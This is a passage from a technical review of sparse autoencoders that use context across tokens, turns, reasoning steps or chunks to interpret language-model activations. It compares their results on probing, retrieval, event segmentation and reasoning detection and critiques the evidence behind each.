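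However, the role of punctuation varies between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on logic questions and then set the activations of selected tokens to zero. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for correct answers. The same was true of one layer in DeepSeek and none in Gemma, although punctuation alone was sufficient in three of Gemma's layers. Gemma can therefore store the information required for a correct answer at punctuation marks without depending on them, and the pattern that Luo and colleagues found may not hold for every model.

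### Fixed rates and separate features

After training, a feature's coefficient is the same for all text. If an article on cosmology ends and a recipe begins, the cosmology feature still has half of its state eight tokens into the recipe. An LSTM can avoid this because its forget gate responds to the current input and can clear a unit at once. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no such reset. This may keep coefficients low, since a long memory is a disadvantage wherever the subject changes.

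The recurrence also prevents one feature's past from raising or lowering another's state. Even so, Luo and colleagues found groups of related features, for sports, clinical studies and family life, whose members activated within 16 tokens of one another far more often than chance would predict.

They then tested whether links between features would improve reconstruction, by extending the context correction on a standard BatchTopK SAE so that each earlier feature could also add the directions of eight others. Linking a feature to those that usually activate near it helped only slightly more than linking it to random features whose directions overlapped with its own just as much. Linking it to the features with the most similar directions helped more. This suggests that the useful information from the past lies mostly along a feature's own direction, which supports using the simple recurrence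 for reconstruction. But reconstruction error is a weak test of whether features belong together. A link between "telescope" and "galaxy" could help a reader follow a topic even if it barely changed the error.

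## Should a feature describe a span of text instead of a token?

The T-SAE, TFA and the Persistent SAE all use neighbouring or earlier tokens, but each still learns to reconstruct one token's activation at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that this target encourages an SAE to use some of its limited number of active features on wording and formatting, which leaves fewer for meaning. Training the SAE to give neighbouring tokens similar features doesn't solve this problem, because the features must still capture the details of every word.

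In 2026, three groups built SAEs that produce one code for a whole span of text, such as a chatbot's reply, a step in a calculation or a passage of a few hundred tokens, instead of one for each token.

### What an average keeps and loses

The simplest way to represent a span of $n$ tokens is to average its activations:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}x_t$$

Suppose the activations at 100 tokens each contain a shared topic with strength 1 and a different word with strength 3. An SAE limited to one feature per token picks the word at every token and misses the topic. Averaging the 100 activations leaves the topic at strength 1 but reduces each word to 0.03, so an SAE with the same limit applied to the average picks the topic.

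The same averaging weakens a "not" that occurs once in the passage by 99%, even though that word may reverse the meaning. The average also doesn't record where in the span anything happened, because it stays the same if the activations change places. And it doesn't remove all surface detail, because bullet points or legal boilerplate that recur throughout a passage remain in the average just as a topic does.

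A T-SAE user could therefore argue for keeping a code for every token. These codes show where the topic changes, and users can combine them later to summarize the passage.

### Turn-averaged SAEs

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* averages activations over each turn of a conversation, where a turn is one message from the user or the chatbot. Researchers at Anthropic trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The SAE has 32,768 features, with an average of 128 active per turn, and differs from a standard SAE only in its input. Averaging reduced 266 million tokens to 1.58 million training examples, or about 170 tokens per turn.

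The turn-averaged SAE reconstructed turn averages with a normalised error of 0.097, compared with 0.355 for a per-token SAE. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE's error was 1.799, worse than a reconstruction of all zeros, while the per-token SAE's was 0.162. The gap on single tokens overstates what averaging loses, because an SAE does poorly on any kind of input it wasn't trained on, as the per-token SAE did on turn averages.

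A nested SAE learns to reconstruct the turn average with half its features and each token with its full dictionary. Its errors were 0.116 and 0.167, respectively, close to those of the two specialised SAEs. A single dictionary can therefore reconstruct both with little loss of accuracy.

To compare the features themselves, the researchers had Claude summarize each of 2,000 held-out turns under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and intended audience. A judge model then saw two lists of feature descriptions and chose the one that covered the summary more completely. In a second test, the judge used one list to pick the right turn from ten candidates. For the SAEs that encode tokens, the researchers pooled each feature over the turn by taking either the sum or the maximum of its strengths.

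| Feature list | Wins on completeness | Right turn out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Per-token, maximum | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| Per-token, sum | 60.2% | 87.0% |
| Nested, sum | 31.5% | 70.6% |

The rankings differ because an unusual word makes a turn easy to identify but reveals little about its tone or purpose. Turn-averaged features are therefore better for describing a reply but worse for recognising it.

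The completeness result depends on the judge and how it is prompted. When the researchers supplied the opening of the judge's answer, a common way to enforce a format, the turn-averaged list won only 49.1% of the time. With a second judge model, it won 82.7% of the time with such an opening and 62.7% without. Text similarity between the descriptions and the summaries, measured without a judge, also favored turn-averaged features, but only at 0.663 against 0.647 for summed per-token features. The descriptions are also not quite comparable, because the model that wrote them was given whole turns for the turn-averaged features and highlighted tokens for the per-token ones, which encourages narrower descriptions of the per-token features.

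In one published example, the chatbot wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. One of the active turn-averaged features was described as incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the active per-token features included some for digits and arithmetic but none for the error. The turn-averaged feature may detect mistakes, or it may detect a kind of puzzle that this chatbot nearly always gets wrong. Telling which would require testing the feature on correct answers to the same puzzle.

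### From a turn back to its tokens

A turn-averaged feature has one strength for the whole turn, so it can't show which token activated it. The researchers instead estimated how much a feature $A$ in one turn influences a feature $B$ in a later layer, in the same turn or a later one:

$$W_{A\to B} = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{t} a_{A,t}\,(d_A^{\top} g_t)$$

Here $n_A$ is the number of tokens in $A$'s turn, $a_{A,t}$ is the strength of $A$ at token $t$, and $d_A$ is its direction. The gradient $g_t$ measures how much $B$'s input, averaged over $B$'s turn, would change if the activation at token $t$ changed slightly. For a turn-averaged feature, $a_{A,t}$ is the same at every token, so only the gradient varies. The terms of the sum therefore show where in $A$'s turn $B$ is sensitive to a change, but not where $A$ occurs.

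The main benefit of describing spans is a smaller graph of influences. With four layers and 128 features, a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens gives about 5,000 nodes, compared with 128,000 for per-token features. The researchers tested the graphs with a 12-paragraph set of instructions and eight questions, each relevant to one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the influence rose for all eight questions, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Per-token features gave increases of 0.4 to 1.9 points, so in this test the smaller graph was easier to read but no more accurate.

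### Step-level SAEs for reasoning

An average treats a span as if it had no past. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, designed an SAE that takes the past into account. They split written solutions to mathematics and coding problems into steps at punctuation marks or line breaks. The encoder reads the earlier steps $C_k$ and the current step, and produces one sparse code $f_k$. The decoder receives the earlier steps and the code, and must write the current step again, token by token:

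$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(w_i \mid C_k, f_k, w_{<i}) + \lambda\lVert f_k\rVert_1$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_L$ are the tokens of the step. If the step copies a number from an earlier one, the decoder can look it up, so the code needs to record only which number to use. The code thus plays the same part as TFA's novel component, but for a step of reasoning instead of a token.

This method is only loosely related to a standard SAE. Its target is text rather than an activation. Its code has no more entries than the encoder's activation, and between 16% and 29% of them are active on average. The encoder and decoder are language models that started as copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B and were trained further, so the features describe how the trained encoder summarises a step, which may differ from how the original model represents it.

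Yang and colleagues trained probes on these step-level codes and on codes from a token-level SAE, using a small Transformer to combine the token-level codes across each step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the step-level probes predicted a step's length with an error of about 2 tokens, against 26 for the token-level probes. They also predicted the step's first token far better. Yang and colleagues infer from this that language models partly encode such properties before generating a step. The experiment can't show this, because the encoder receives the finished step, and its codes must include the step's length and first token for the decoder to reconstruct it.

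Predicting whether a step is correct is a harder test, since the decoder doesn't need that information. On GSM8K, the step-level probes scored 79% and 81%, the token-level probe 74%, and a constant guess 70%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the token-level probe did best, scoring 86.9%, while the step-level probes scored 82.7% and 86.2%. Yang and colleagues also used the predicted correctness to weight a vote among 16 sampled answers. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 46.2% to 46.8% for Qwen and from 16.6% to 19.4% for Llama.

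To check that the code leaves out the background, they decoded codes in the context of a different problem. Judge models scored the resulting text at least 4.9 out of 5 for independence from the original context. But the judges were told to score nonsense highly too, as long as it didn't repeat that context. The test is good evidence that the code contains little background, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning is preserved when the code is decoded in a different context.

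### Three chunk-level SAEs

Wang and colleagues returned to averages and varied the target. They took pairs of adjacent chunks, $A$ and $B$, from documents in the Pile, each 32 to 512 tokens long. Qwen3.5-9B-Base processed the two chunks separately, so the activations in one contain nothing that the model read in the other. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations at layer 21, and let $\hat{y}(\mu)$ be the SAE's output for input $\mu$. The three designs are:

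- **Mean-Chunk** reconstructs its own input, with the loss $\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\rVert_2^2$.
- **Cross-Chunk** predicts the neighbour, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\rVert_2^2\right)$.
- **Joint-Chunk** does both with one code. The whole code reconstructs $\mu_A$, and the features in the first half of the dictionary also predict $\mu_B$. In the main experiments, the neighbour's error has a quarter of the weight.

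If one chunk describes a volcanic eruption and the next an evacuation, a feature for volcanoes helps predict the neighbour, but a feature for the exact phrasing does not. Training therefore pushes Cross-Chunk to discard recurring surface detail that Mean-Chunk keeps. The averages of neighbouring chunks were fairly predictable. An ordinary neural network without a sparsity limit explained 68% of their variance, and Joint-Chunk explained 67%.

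These designs differ in how much they use the sequence of tokens, beyond what the language model has already put into the activations.

| Design | Input | Target | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | one activation | the same activation, plus agreement with a neighbour | which tokens are adjacent |
| Turn-averaged, Mean-Chunk | average of a span | the same average | which tokens belong together |
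| Cross-Chunk, Joint-Chunk | average of a span | the neighbouring average (Joint-Chunk: also its own) | which tokens belong together and which spans are adjacent |
| Step-level | earlier steps and the current one | the text of the current step | which steps and tokens come first |

Cross-Chunk learns to predict in both directions, so swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves its loss unchanged. Of these designs, only the step-level SAE distinguishes earlier text from later text.

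### Pooling doubles the share of high-level features

Wang and colleagues trained all three designs, along with a BatchTopK SAE and a T-SAE, on the same billion tokens, with 65,536 features and a budget of 128. Comparing BatchTopK with Mean-Chunk shows the effect of pooling, and comparing Mean-Chunk with Cross-Chunk shows the effect of predicting a neighbour.

To compare how many high-level features each dictionary had, they drew 1,000 features at random from each and showed a judge model ten passages in which each feature was strongly active. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a concept and no rule about wording or format could explain the pattern. Mean-Chunk had 34.8% high-level features, BatchTopK 17.2% and the T-SAE 16.8%. With samples of this size, each figure could be off by about 3 points by chance. Joint-Chunk SAEs with heavier weights on the neighbour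 had 29.5% to 34.4%, so the increase comes from pooling, and predicting a neighbour adds nothing to it.

The T-SAE's low figure is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because its loss rewards agreement for only a fifth of the features. Even if half of those features were high-level, and the rest of the dictionary resembled BatchTopK's, the total would be about 24%. Counting the high-level group separately would test the T-SAE better.

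### Predicting a neighbour improves retrieval and classification

The retrieval test was to find another chunk from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks shared at most 10% of their distinct words. Cross-Chunk placed the right one in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the T-SAE, the best token-level method, and 0.7% for random guessing. All the chunk-level SAEs beat the token-level ones, and Cross-Chunk was clearly the best, so both pooling and prediction helped.

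Wang and colleagues also ran the search with the original activations, without an SAE. They plot this dense baseline as a dashed line on the retrieval chart but don't give its value in the text. The comparison matters because the 77.0% result shows that the sparse code keeps the information needed for search, but not that it improves on the original activations.

The task behind the 13-point gap also suits Cross-Chunk, which was trained on nearly the same task, predicting one chunk of a document from another. This T-SAE was trained partly against the task, because its loss pushes apart the codes of tokens from the same passage.

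Classification separates the two effects more clearly. Wang and colleagues encoded scientific papers from eight fields and checked whether the papers with the most similar codes came from the same field. They also assigned each paper from 2023 or later to the most common field among its ten nearest earlier papers.

| SAE | Neighbours in the same field | Later papers assigned correctly |
|---|---|---|
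| BatchTopK | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| T-SAE | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Pooling alone made no clear difference here. Predicting a neighbour added about 4 points overall, but the token-level SAEs did better on economics and mathematics. A trained probe on Cross-Chunk codes reached 82.9% on the later papers, the highest score among the five SAEs.

### Detecting backtracking without "wait"

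Language models often write "wait" when they abandon a plan, so a feature that seems to detect backtracking may only detect the word. To test this, Wang and colleagues had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each kind, they used 400 passages to choose one feature from each SAE, and set a cutoff that let the feature respond to at most 5% of unrelated documents. On the other 100 passages of each kind, the T-SAE detected the most reasoning of any method.

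The language model then rewrote those 100 passages twice, once keeping the reasoning but removing the cue words, and once keeping the cue words but removing the reasoning. In the version without cue words, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the backtracking, while BatchTopK and the T-SAE detected under 5%, about the rate at which they could respond to unrelated text.

The test was especially hard for the token-level methods because the rewriting removed the words where their chosen features had been most active, with no equivalent step for Mean-Chunk. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that people searching real text will often want passages without such words. That is a good reason to run the test, but the result measures dependence on particular words more than overall ability to recognise reasoning.

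A broader score averages the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages ignored, over all five kinds of reasoning. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, the T-SAE 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk 59.2% to 64.0%. A feature that never responded to anything would score 50%. The chunk-level SAEs do better, but by a much smaller margin than in the backtracking result.

### Does pooling token codes put them at a disadvantage?

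For retrieval and classification, Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level codes only after the threshold had removed the weaker features. This can lose information that averaging cannot recover. In the 100-token example, the topic never passes the threshold at any single token, so it is missing from the average.

A useful control would average the feature strengths before applying the threshold. Since the encoder is linear up to that point, this is the same as giving the average activation to the per-token SAE. The error of 0.355 in the turn-averaged experiments suggests that the SAE's dictionary would fit such inputs poorly, but the SAE might still retrieve the right passages.

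How the pooled codes are compared also matters. Suppose two passages on different topics both have a comma feature with a pooled strength of 10, and each has its own topic feature with strength 2. Their cosine similarity is 100/104, or 0.96. Reducing the comma feature to 0.5 in both lowers the similarity to 0.06. Wang and colleagues used plain cosine similarity, which lets common features dominate in this way.

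In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how much a different scoring rule can help. They trained token-level SAEs on models built for document search, summed each feature's strengths over a document and took the square root. They then ranked documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives less weight to terms found in many documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, this scored 0.474 with the search model Contriever, against 0.415 for the model's own cosine scoring, and 0.526 with the stronger Nomic, against 0.521. Plain dot products on the same SAE codes did not work. The gain may not carry over to Qwen3.5-9B-Base, because Contriever and Nomic had learned to represent documents for search. With an ordinary BERT model, the method scored only 0.245.

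Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, took each feature's maximum over a document instead of its average, using an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. When they searched for texts with a given property using only the features relevant to it, their codes matched or beat the alternatives, including dense embeddings.

In the reasoning test, Wang and colleagues scored each token-level feature by its highest strength at any token. To check the effect of pooling, they also tried averaging the strengths within 128-token chunks before taking the highest. BatchTopK then missed 31 percentage points more of the original backtracking passages, but it also ignored 24 points more of the cue-only ones. The T-SAE's results changed by no more than 5 points, so pooling is unlikely to explain its weakness on this test. The retrieval comparison with Cross-Chunk used the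 T-SAE's whole code. A fairer comparison would use only its high-level features and give less weight to those active in most documents.

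## Do the new features track topic and context better?

The T-SAE and the Persistent SAE keep a code for every token, unlike chunk-level SAEs, so researchers can test whether a probe predicts the topic of the surrounding text from a single token's code. Most of these tests use MMLU exam questions, which cover 57 subjects.

### Probing for subject, question and part of speech

Bhalla and colleagues encoded the last 20 tokens of each question and trained probes to predict the exam subject, the particular question and the part of speech. The probes used either all of the roughly 16,000 features or just 1, 5, 10 or 20 of them, selected as in SAEBench.

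On both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the T-SAE's codes predicted the subject and the source question better than those of the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs, and predicted part of speech about as well. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia and on FineFineWeb, a collection of web pages sorted by field. Bhalla and colleagues show the accuracies only as curves, but the axis ranges on the Gemma charts roughly indicate how hard the predictions were. For subject, the axes run from about 0.65 to 0.95 on MMLU, 0.4 to 0.7 on Wikipedia and 0.2 to 0.5 on FineFineWeb.

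The charts also include probes trained directly on the language model's activations. Bhalla and colleagues claim that the T-SAE has an advantage over the other SAEs, but not over the raw activations. The T-SAE computes each code from one activation, so the code can't contain information about the subject that the activation lacks. It can only make the information easier for a simple probe to use, for example by concentrating it in five features when the activation spreads it over hundreds of entries.

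### Recognising a question or its subject

High accuracy on the source question shows that the T-SAE's training generalizes to exam questions. But it is weak evidence that the features represent meaning, because the contrastive loss trains the high-level group of features to tell texts apart.

The subject label is a better test, because two astronomy questions may have few words in common. But it works only if the probe is tested on new questions. Suppose each of 20 astronomy questions activates its own feature. A probe with those 20 features could label every token in those questions correctly, even though none of the features represents astronomy. Bhalla and colleagues do not say whether they kept each question's tokens together when they split the data into training and test sets.

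The same problem affects the t-SNE maps, which place similar codes close together in two dimensions. On Pythia-160M, the T-SAE's high-level codes clustered by subject and by question, while its low-level codes and those of the standard SAEs clustered mainly by part of speech. The raw activations showed a mixture. A T-SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a fifth of the usual number of steps gave similar maps. However, if the 20 tokens of each question form a clump, colouring the map by subject will always produce clumps of a single colour. Plotting one average point per question would show whether questions on the same subject lie together.

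### Syntax in both groups of features

Bhalla and colleagues also probed the T-SAE's two groups separately. The high-level group predicted subject and source question better than the low-level group, as intended. The two groups predicted part of speech about equally well. In the Matryoshka SAE, the inner dictionary accounted for almost all of the accuracy on all three labels.

The T-SAE thus concentrates topic in its high-level features, but syntax remains there too. This fits Wang and colleagues' objection that the T-SAE's training still rewards surface detail. Anyone who reads only the high-level features to follow a topic can expect to find grammatical features among them.

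The two groups differ more clearly in how fast their codes change. On Gemma-2-2B, one measure of the ratio of fast to slow variation was 3.9 for the high-level group and 14.0 for the low-level group, compared with 7.9 and 9.2 for the two parts of the Matryoshka SAE. But when Luo and colleagues retrained the T-SAE and measured persistence along each feature's direction, they found no clear separation between the groups. They measured persistence in the activations rather than the codes, so the high-level codes can still be smoother even if their directions in the activations are no more persistent.

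### Where one passage ends and another begins

The T-SAE's most active features changed at the boundaries in the spliced text described earlier, which runs from a biology question to a mathematics question. Bhalla and colleagues repeated the test with a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita. The T-SAE's features again changed from one passage to the next, and one that an automatic description linked to worship and spiritual practices was active in the Gita passage. On the same text, a Matryoshka SAE's most active features fluctuated from token to token and stayed in use across all three passages.

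This comparison covers only the most active features. Standard SAEs often have a few strong features that are active throughout a text, so the plot can leave out topic features even when the dictionary contains them. Some of the T-SAE's most active features also describe things other than topics. In the text with the biology question, the descriptions of its top eight include formal language, numbers and years, and quoted speech.

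The passages differ in style as well as subject, so a feature for old-fashioned prose would change at the same boundaries as one for physics. A harder test would join passages with the same style but different subjects, such as two encyclopedia articles.

Some T-SAE features stayed active in later, unrelated passages, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to context that the language model retains. They could check this by running the later passage through the model without the earlier text, which should turn the features off if that explanation is right. A feature that stays active responds to something in the later passage, and its description may be too narrow.

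This leakage also complicates the use of subject labels on spliced text. Just after a boundary, the correct label is the new subject, but the activation may still contain information about the old one. A code that represents both subjects may describe the activation accurately and still lower the probe's score.

### Ranking features by persistence

Luo and colleagues tested subject tracking on MMLU text in which the subject changed at known points. They joined equal-length segments from five subjects and labelled each token with the subject of its segment. They kept the test documents out of training, which prevents a probe from succeeding merely by recognising questions it has already seen.

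They then gave the probe a growing share of the Persistent SAE's features, starting with those that had the highest persistence coefficients. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score for a subject to a random token from that subject than to a random token from another. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Features available to the probe | BatchTopK, random order | Persistent SAE, random order | Persistent SAE, slowest first |
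|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (82) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 1% (164) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 5% (819) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 10% (1,638) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 100% (16,384) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of features did almost as well as the whole dictionary. They also did nearly as well as the features ranked most informative using the subject labels. The persistence coefficients come from reconstruction alone, so a researcher with no labels can use them to find a small group of features that follows the subject.

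The comparison with BatchTopK is less informative at small shares of the dictionary. A BatchTopK SAE has about 20 active features per token, so a random 1% of its dictionary contains only 0.2 of them on average. For at least four in five tokens, the probe receives only zeros, so an AUC near 0.5 is almost inevitable even if the dictionary contains excellent topic features.

Luo and colleagues applied the label-based ranking only to the Persistent SAE. Applying it to BatchTopK as well would show whether a small group of standard features could work as well. Standard SAE features could also be ranked without labels, by their persistence, which Luo and colleagues measured before designing their method. The T-SAE was also at a disadvantage, because they ranked its high-level group before its low-level group but put the features within each group in random order.

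With all features available, BatchTopK scored 0.79, only 0.04 below the Persistent SAE, so the per-token SAE also captured most of the subject information. The Persistent SAE improves on it mainly by concentrating that information in fewer features, and 82 of them are enough to match BatchTopK's entire dictionary.

The t-SNE maps fit this account. Luo and colleagues plotted tokens from 100 MMLU sequences in five subjects. The states of the slowest 1% of features separated the subjects more clearly than the raw activations did. As they added faster features, the clusters gradually merged, and with the slowest 80% the subjects were about as mixed as with BatchTopK. On Gemma-2-2B, the high-level features of the retrained T-SAE separated only European history from the other four subjects.

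### How much of the similarity comes from smoothing?

Luo and colleagues also compared tokens within a single sequence on Gemma-2-2B. It consisted of one sentence each from biology, physics, business ethics and government. They subtracted the sequence's average from each token's code and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens. The average similarity within sentences exceeded the average across sentences by 0.57 for the Persistent SAE's slow states, and by 0.14 for the T-SAE's high-level group. BatchTopK and Matryoshka showed almost no difference. TFA's predictable component also separated the subjects less clearly than the slow states did. (Lubana and colleagues had used a similar analysis to look for event boundaries in stories, which the next section covers.)

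The figures of 0.57 and 0.14 come from one example, so they are weak evidence about typical texts. They may also have a simpler explanation than subject tracking. Each state is a running average, so nearby tokens have similar states whatever the text is about, and tokens in the same sentence are nearer to each other than tokens in different sentences.

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose the new strengths are random noise, independent across tokens, and each sentence has 25 tokens. If every feature has a coefficient of 0.9, the correlation between two states $k$ tokens apart is $0.9^k$. After subtracting the sequence average, the gap between similarities within and across sentences is about 0.5, even though the sequence has no subjects. With a coefficient of 0.8, the gap is just under 0.3. The example slow features that Luo and colleagues published for Gemma-2-2B have coefficients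 between 0.77 and 0.92, so smoothing alone could account for much of the 0.57.

Before smoothing, the same slow features had an average similarity of 0.17 within sentences and 0.14 across them, a gap of only 0.03. Luo and colleagues conclude that the subject signal comes from accumulating activations over time. They may be right, since averaging can strengthen a weak signal, but the noise in this calculation would also show almost no gap before smoothing and a large one after it.

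A sequence that returns to an earlier subject would help distinguish the two explanations. If the first and fourth sentences were about biology, a code that tracks the subject should be similar in both, whereas smoothing would not make the codes for such distant sentences similar.

Luo and colleagues came close to this in a different experiment. They followed a 256-token segment of MMLU questions with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. For each feature active in the first segment, they identified the eight features that most often activate near it in other texts. These related features were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The original feature showed a smaller difference, and randomly chosen features with similar activation rates and coefficients showed none.

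This is better evidence of subject tracking than the similarity gap, because both versions have the same boundary and the same preceding text. The SAE's memory fades far too soon to explain the effect, so the related features must be activating again in the new document. Luo and colleagues ran this test only on the Persistent SAE, but a standard SAE might show the effect too, since it depends on new activations.

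### Labels that stay the same throughout a passage

Subject and source question stay the same throughout a passage, which favours any method that averages over time. Suppose a probe's score is +1 for legal text and −1 for cookery, plus noise from individual words with a standard deviation of 2. The probe classifies about 69% of single tokens correctly. A running average with a coefficient of 0.9 reduces the noise to 23% of its original size and raises accuracy to more than 98%. The averaged score takes about seven tokens to change sign after a boundary between passages, but this delay matters little if the passages are long.

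This calculation doesn't require the SAE to learn different features. Smoothing the codes of a trained BatchTopK SAE makes the subject easier to predict, as the section on comparisons between methods explains. So good prediction from slow states doesn't by itself show that the Persistent SAE has learned topic features that a standard SAE lacks.

The T-SAE's encoder reads one activation at a time, so it can't average out noise from neighbouring words, and its advantage over the other SAEs must come from the features it learned. But the contrastive loss trained those features on an objective closely related to the labels.

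Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed that sparse probing tests whether an SAE represents concepts crisply or decomposes activations completely. In the subject results, for example, a group of 82 features can predict a token's subject even if no single feature represents a subject, and a high score doesn't show what else those features respond to.

Labels that change within a passage would be a harder test. In a news report that alternates between a minister's claims and a critic's replies, the topic and much of the vocabulary stay the same while the speaker changes every few sentences. A long running average would mix the two speakers together, and a feature for the topic would not distinguish them.

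## Do the new codes reveal events, sentence structure and relations learned in context?

A code can match a subject label just by changing slowly, because the label stays the same throughout a passage. Lubana and colleagues tested TFA on structure that changes within a text, such as the events of a story, the grammar of a sentence and the turns of a conversation. They compared its predictable and novel codes with the codes of ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, mostly on Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU SAE is the older design, which uses a sparsity penalty instead of a limit on active features. Several of the tests gave similar results on Llama-3.1-8B, although the SAEs for that model had not finished training.

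The tests compare whole codes, so the results concern which tokens have similar codes, not what any single feature means.

### Smooth paths through stories

The first test used short children's stories from the TinyStories collection. Lubana and colleagues plotted each token's code with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, places similar codes close together. Joining the points in token order gives a path. They measured how much each path winds by its tortuosity, usually defined as its length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends.

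In a story about a baby who chooses a jewelled case as a present, the predictable codes had a tortuosity of 2.8. The raw activations scored 76.9, TopK 86.9, the novel codes 98.2, ReLU 108.6 and BatchTopK 1,069. Under the usual definition, even a smooth path scores very high if it ends near its starting point, so the BatchTopK figure may mostly reflect where the path ended.

The predictable codes also grouped tokens from the same part of the story, whereas standard SAEs tended to group tokens by word, such as the seven occurrences of "and". Other stories and a sample of computer code gave similar results.

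The raw activations wind almost as much as the TopK codes, so TopK did not break up a smooth path. TFA separated a smooth part from these winding activations. Lubana and colleagues compare this to temporal straightening, in which the path of recorded brain states becomes straighter as people follow a story or video. In their plot, only the predictable component is close to straight.

Some of this smoothness follows from TFA's construction. Each predictable code is a weighted average over earlier tokens, and neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their earlier tokens. For example, of the 79 tokens before token 80, 78 also come before token 79. The path can jump only if the attention weights change sharply. Plotting a plain average of the preceding activations would show how much of the drop from 76.9 to 2.8 depends on TFA's learned attention.

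### Similarity within and across events

For a larger test, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with abrupt changes between events, most of them under 150 tokens long. In one of the prompt's three examples, two girls are looking at the stars when one opens a laptop and types a Python program to average their counts. GPT-5 also marked the events, and Lubana and colleagues checked that the marks looked right. They subtracted each story's average code from the codes of its tokens, then compared the cosine similarity of codes from the same event with that of codes from different events.

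The predictable codes had an average similarity of 0.56 within events and about zero across them, compared with 0.12 and 0.01 for BatchTopK. ReLU codes were fairly similar both within and across events. In the ICLR version of Lubana and colleagues' paper, the column labels assign the 0.56 to the novel code, which contradicts the caption and the text.

BatchTopK's codes may still contain information about events despite its low figures. Suppose two tokens each have 20 active features of equal strength and share only three, which together identify the event perfectly. The similarity between their codes is just 0.15. A fairer comparison would measure how often a token's code is more similar to that of another token from the same event than to that of a token from a different event.

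More seriously, smoothing alone can produce such a gap, as it can for the Persistent SAE's slow states. Suppose a story has four events of 30 tokens each, every token has a random vector, and the code is the average of the 30 most recent vectors. Two codes $k$ tokens apart then have a similarity of about $1 - k/30$, or zero beyond 30 tokens. The average similarity is 0.66 within events and 0.08 across them, although the vectors contain no information about events.

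The similarity maps suggest that smoothing alone does not explain the result. The predictable codes form blocks whose edges seem to match the event boundaries, whereas a sliding average would produce a band of even width along the diagonal. Comparing pairs of tokens that are the same distance apart would test this directly. If the code tracks events, the codes for two tokens ten positions apart should be less similar when a boundary lies between them.

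The prediction-only baseline, which has no novel code, is close to an averaging control. In the preprint, its codes still formed blocks that reflected events, but the blocks were less clear and the codes followed more winding paths. This suggests that attention to earlier tokens is enough to produce some block structure, and that joint training with the novel code makes that structure clearer.

### Adding noise

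Lubana and colleagues then added random noise to the activations before encoding them. They expected the noise to switch off weak features and leave the strongest temporal structure visible. As the noise increased, the blocks in the predictable codes merged into larger ones, which they interpret as a sign that the codes represent events at several scales. TFA's reconstructions of the original activations also worsened more slowly than those of the standard SAEs, whose variance explained eventually fell to about zero.

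Averaging would produce at least part of this robustness, because it reduces noise that is independent at each token, whereas a per-token SAE uses only one noisy activation at a time. The merging blocks are more informative, but they could also arise if noise obscured the differences between tokens and made the attention weights more even. The larger blocks would support the interpretation in terms of scale only if they matched larger events marked in advance.

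### Slow and fast parts of the signal

In another test, Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, to split the activations themselves into slowly and quickly changing parts. They put the boundary at one cycle every 20 tokens, a tenth of the highest measurable frequency. Each part contained about half of the signal.

They then compared each half with each kind of code using centred kernel alignment. This method tabulates the similarities between all pairs of tokens, once for the half and once for the code, and measures how well the two tables agree. A score of 1 means that the tables differ only in scale, if at all.

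| Code | Similarity to the slow half | Similarity to the fast half |
|---|---|---|
| TFA, predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| TFA, novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ReLU | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The split between predictable and novel codes therefore closely matches the split between slow and fast content. This was not guaranteed, since attention could also retrieve fast-changing material, such as an earlier occurrence of the same name. But a moving average of the activations would probably also score high on the slow half and low on the fast half, because it removes fast waves.

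Standard SAEs favour the fast half, but their scores of 0.35 to 0.37 show that they retain some slow structure. The table has no scores for the raw activations, which contain both halves in equal amounts. If the activations scored 0.5 on the slow half, for example, the standard SAEs would have lost much less slow structure than the comparison with 0.75 suggests.

### "The old man the boat"

A garden-path sentence leads readers towards a wrong interpretation and then forces them to revise it. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "the old man" to be a person. The last two words show that "man" is a verb and that the sentence means old people crew the boat.

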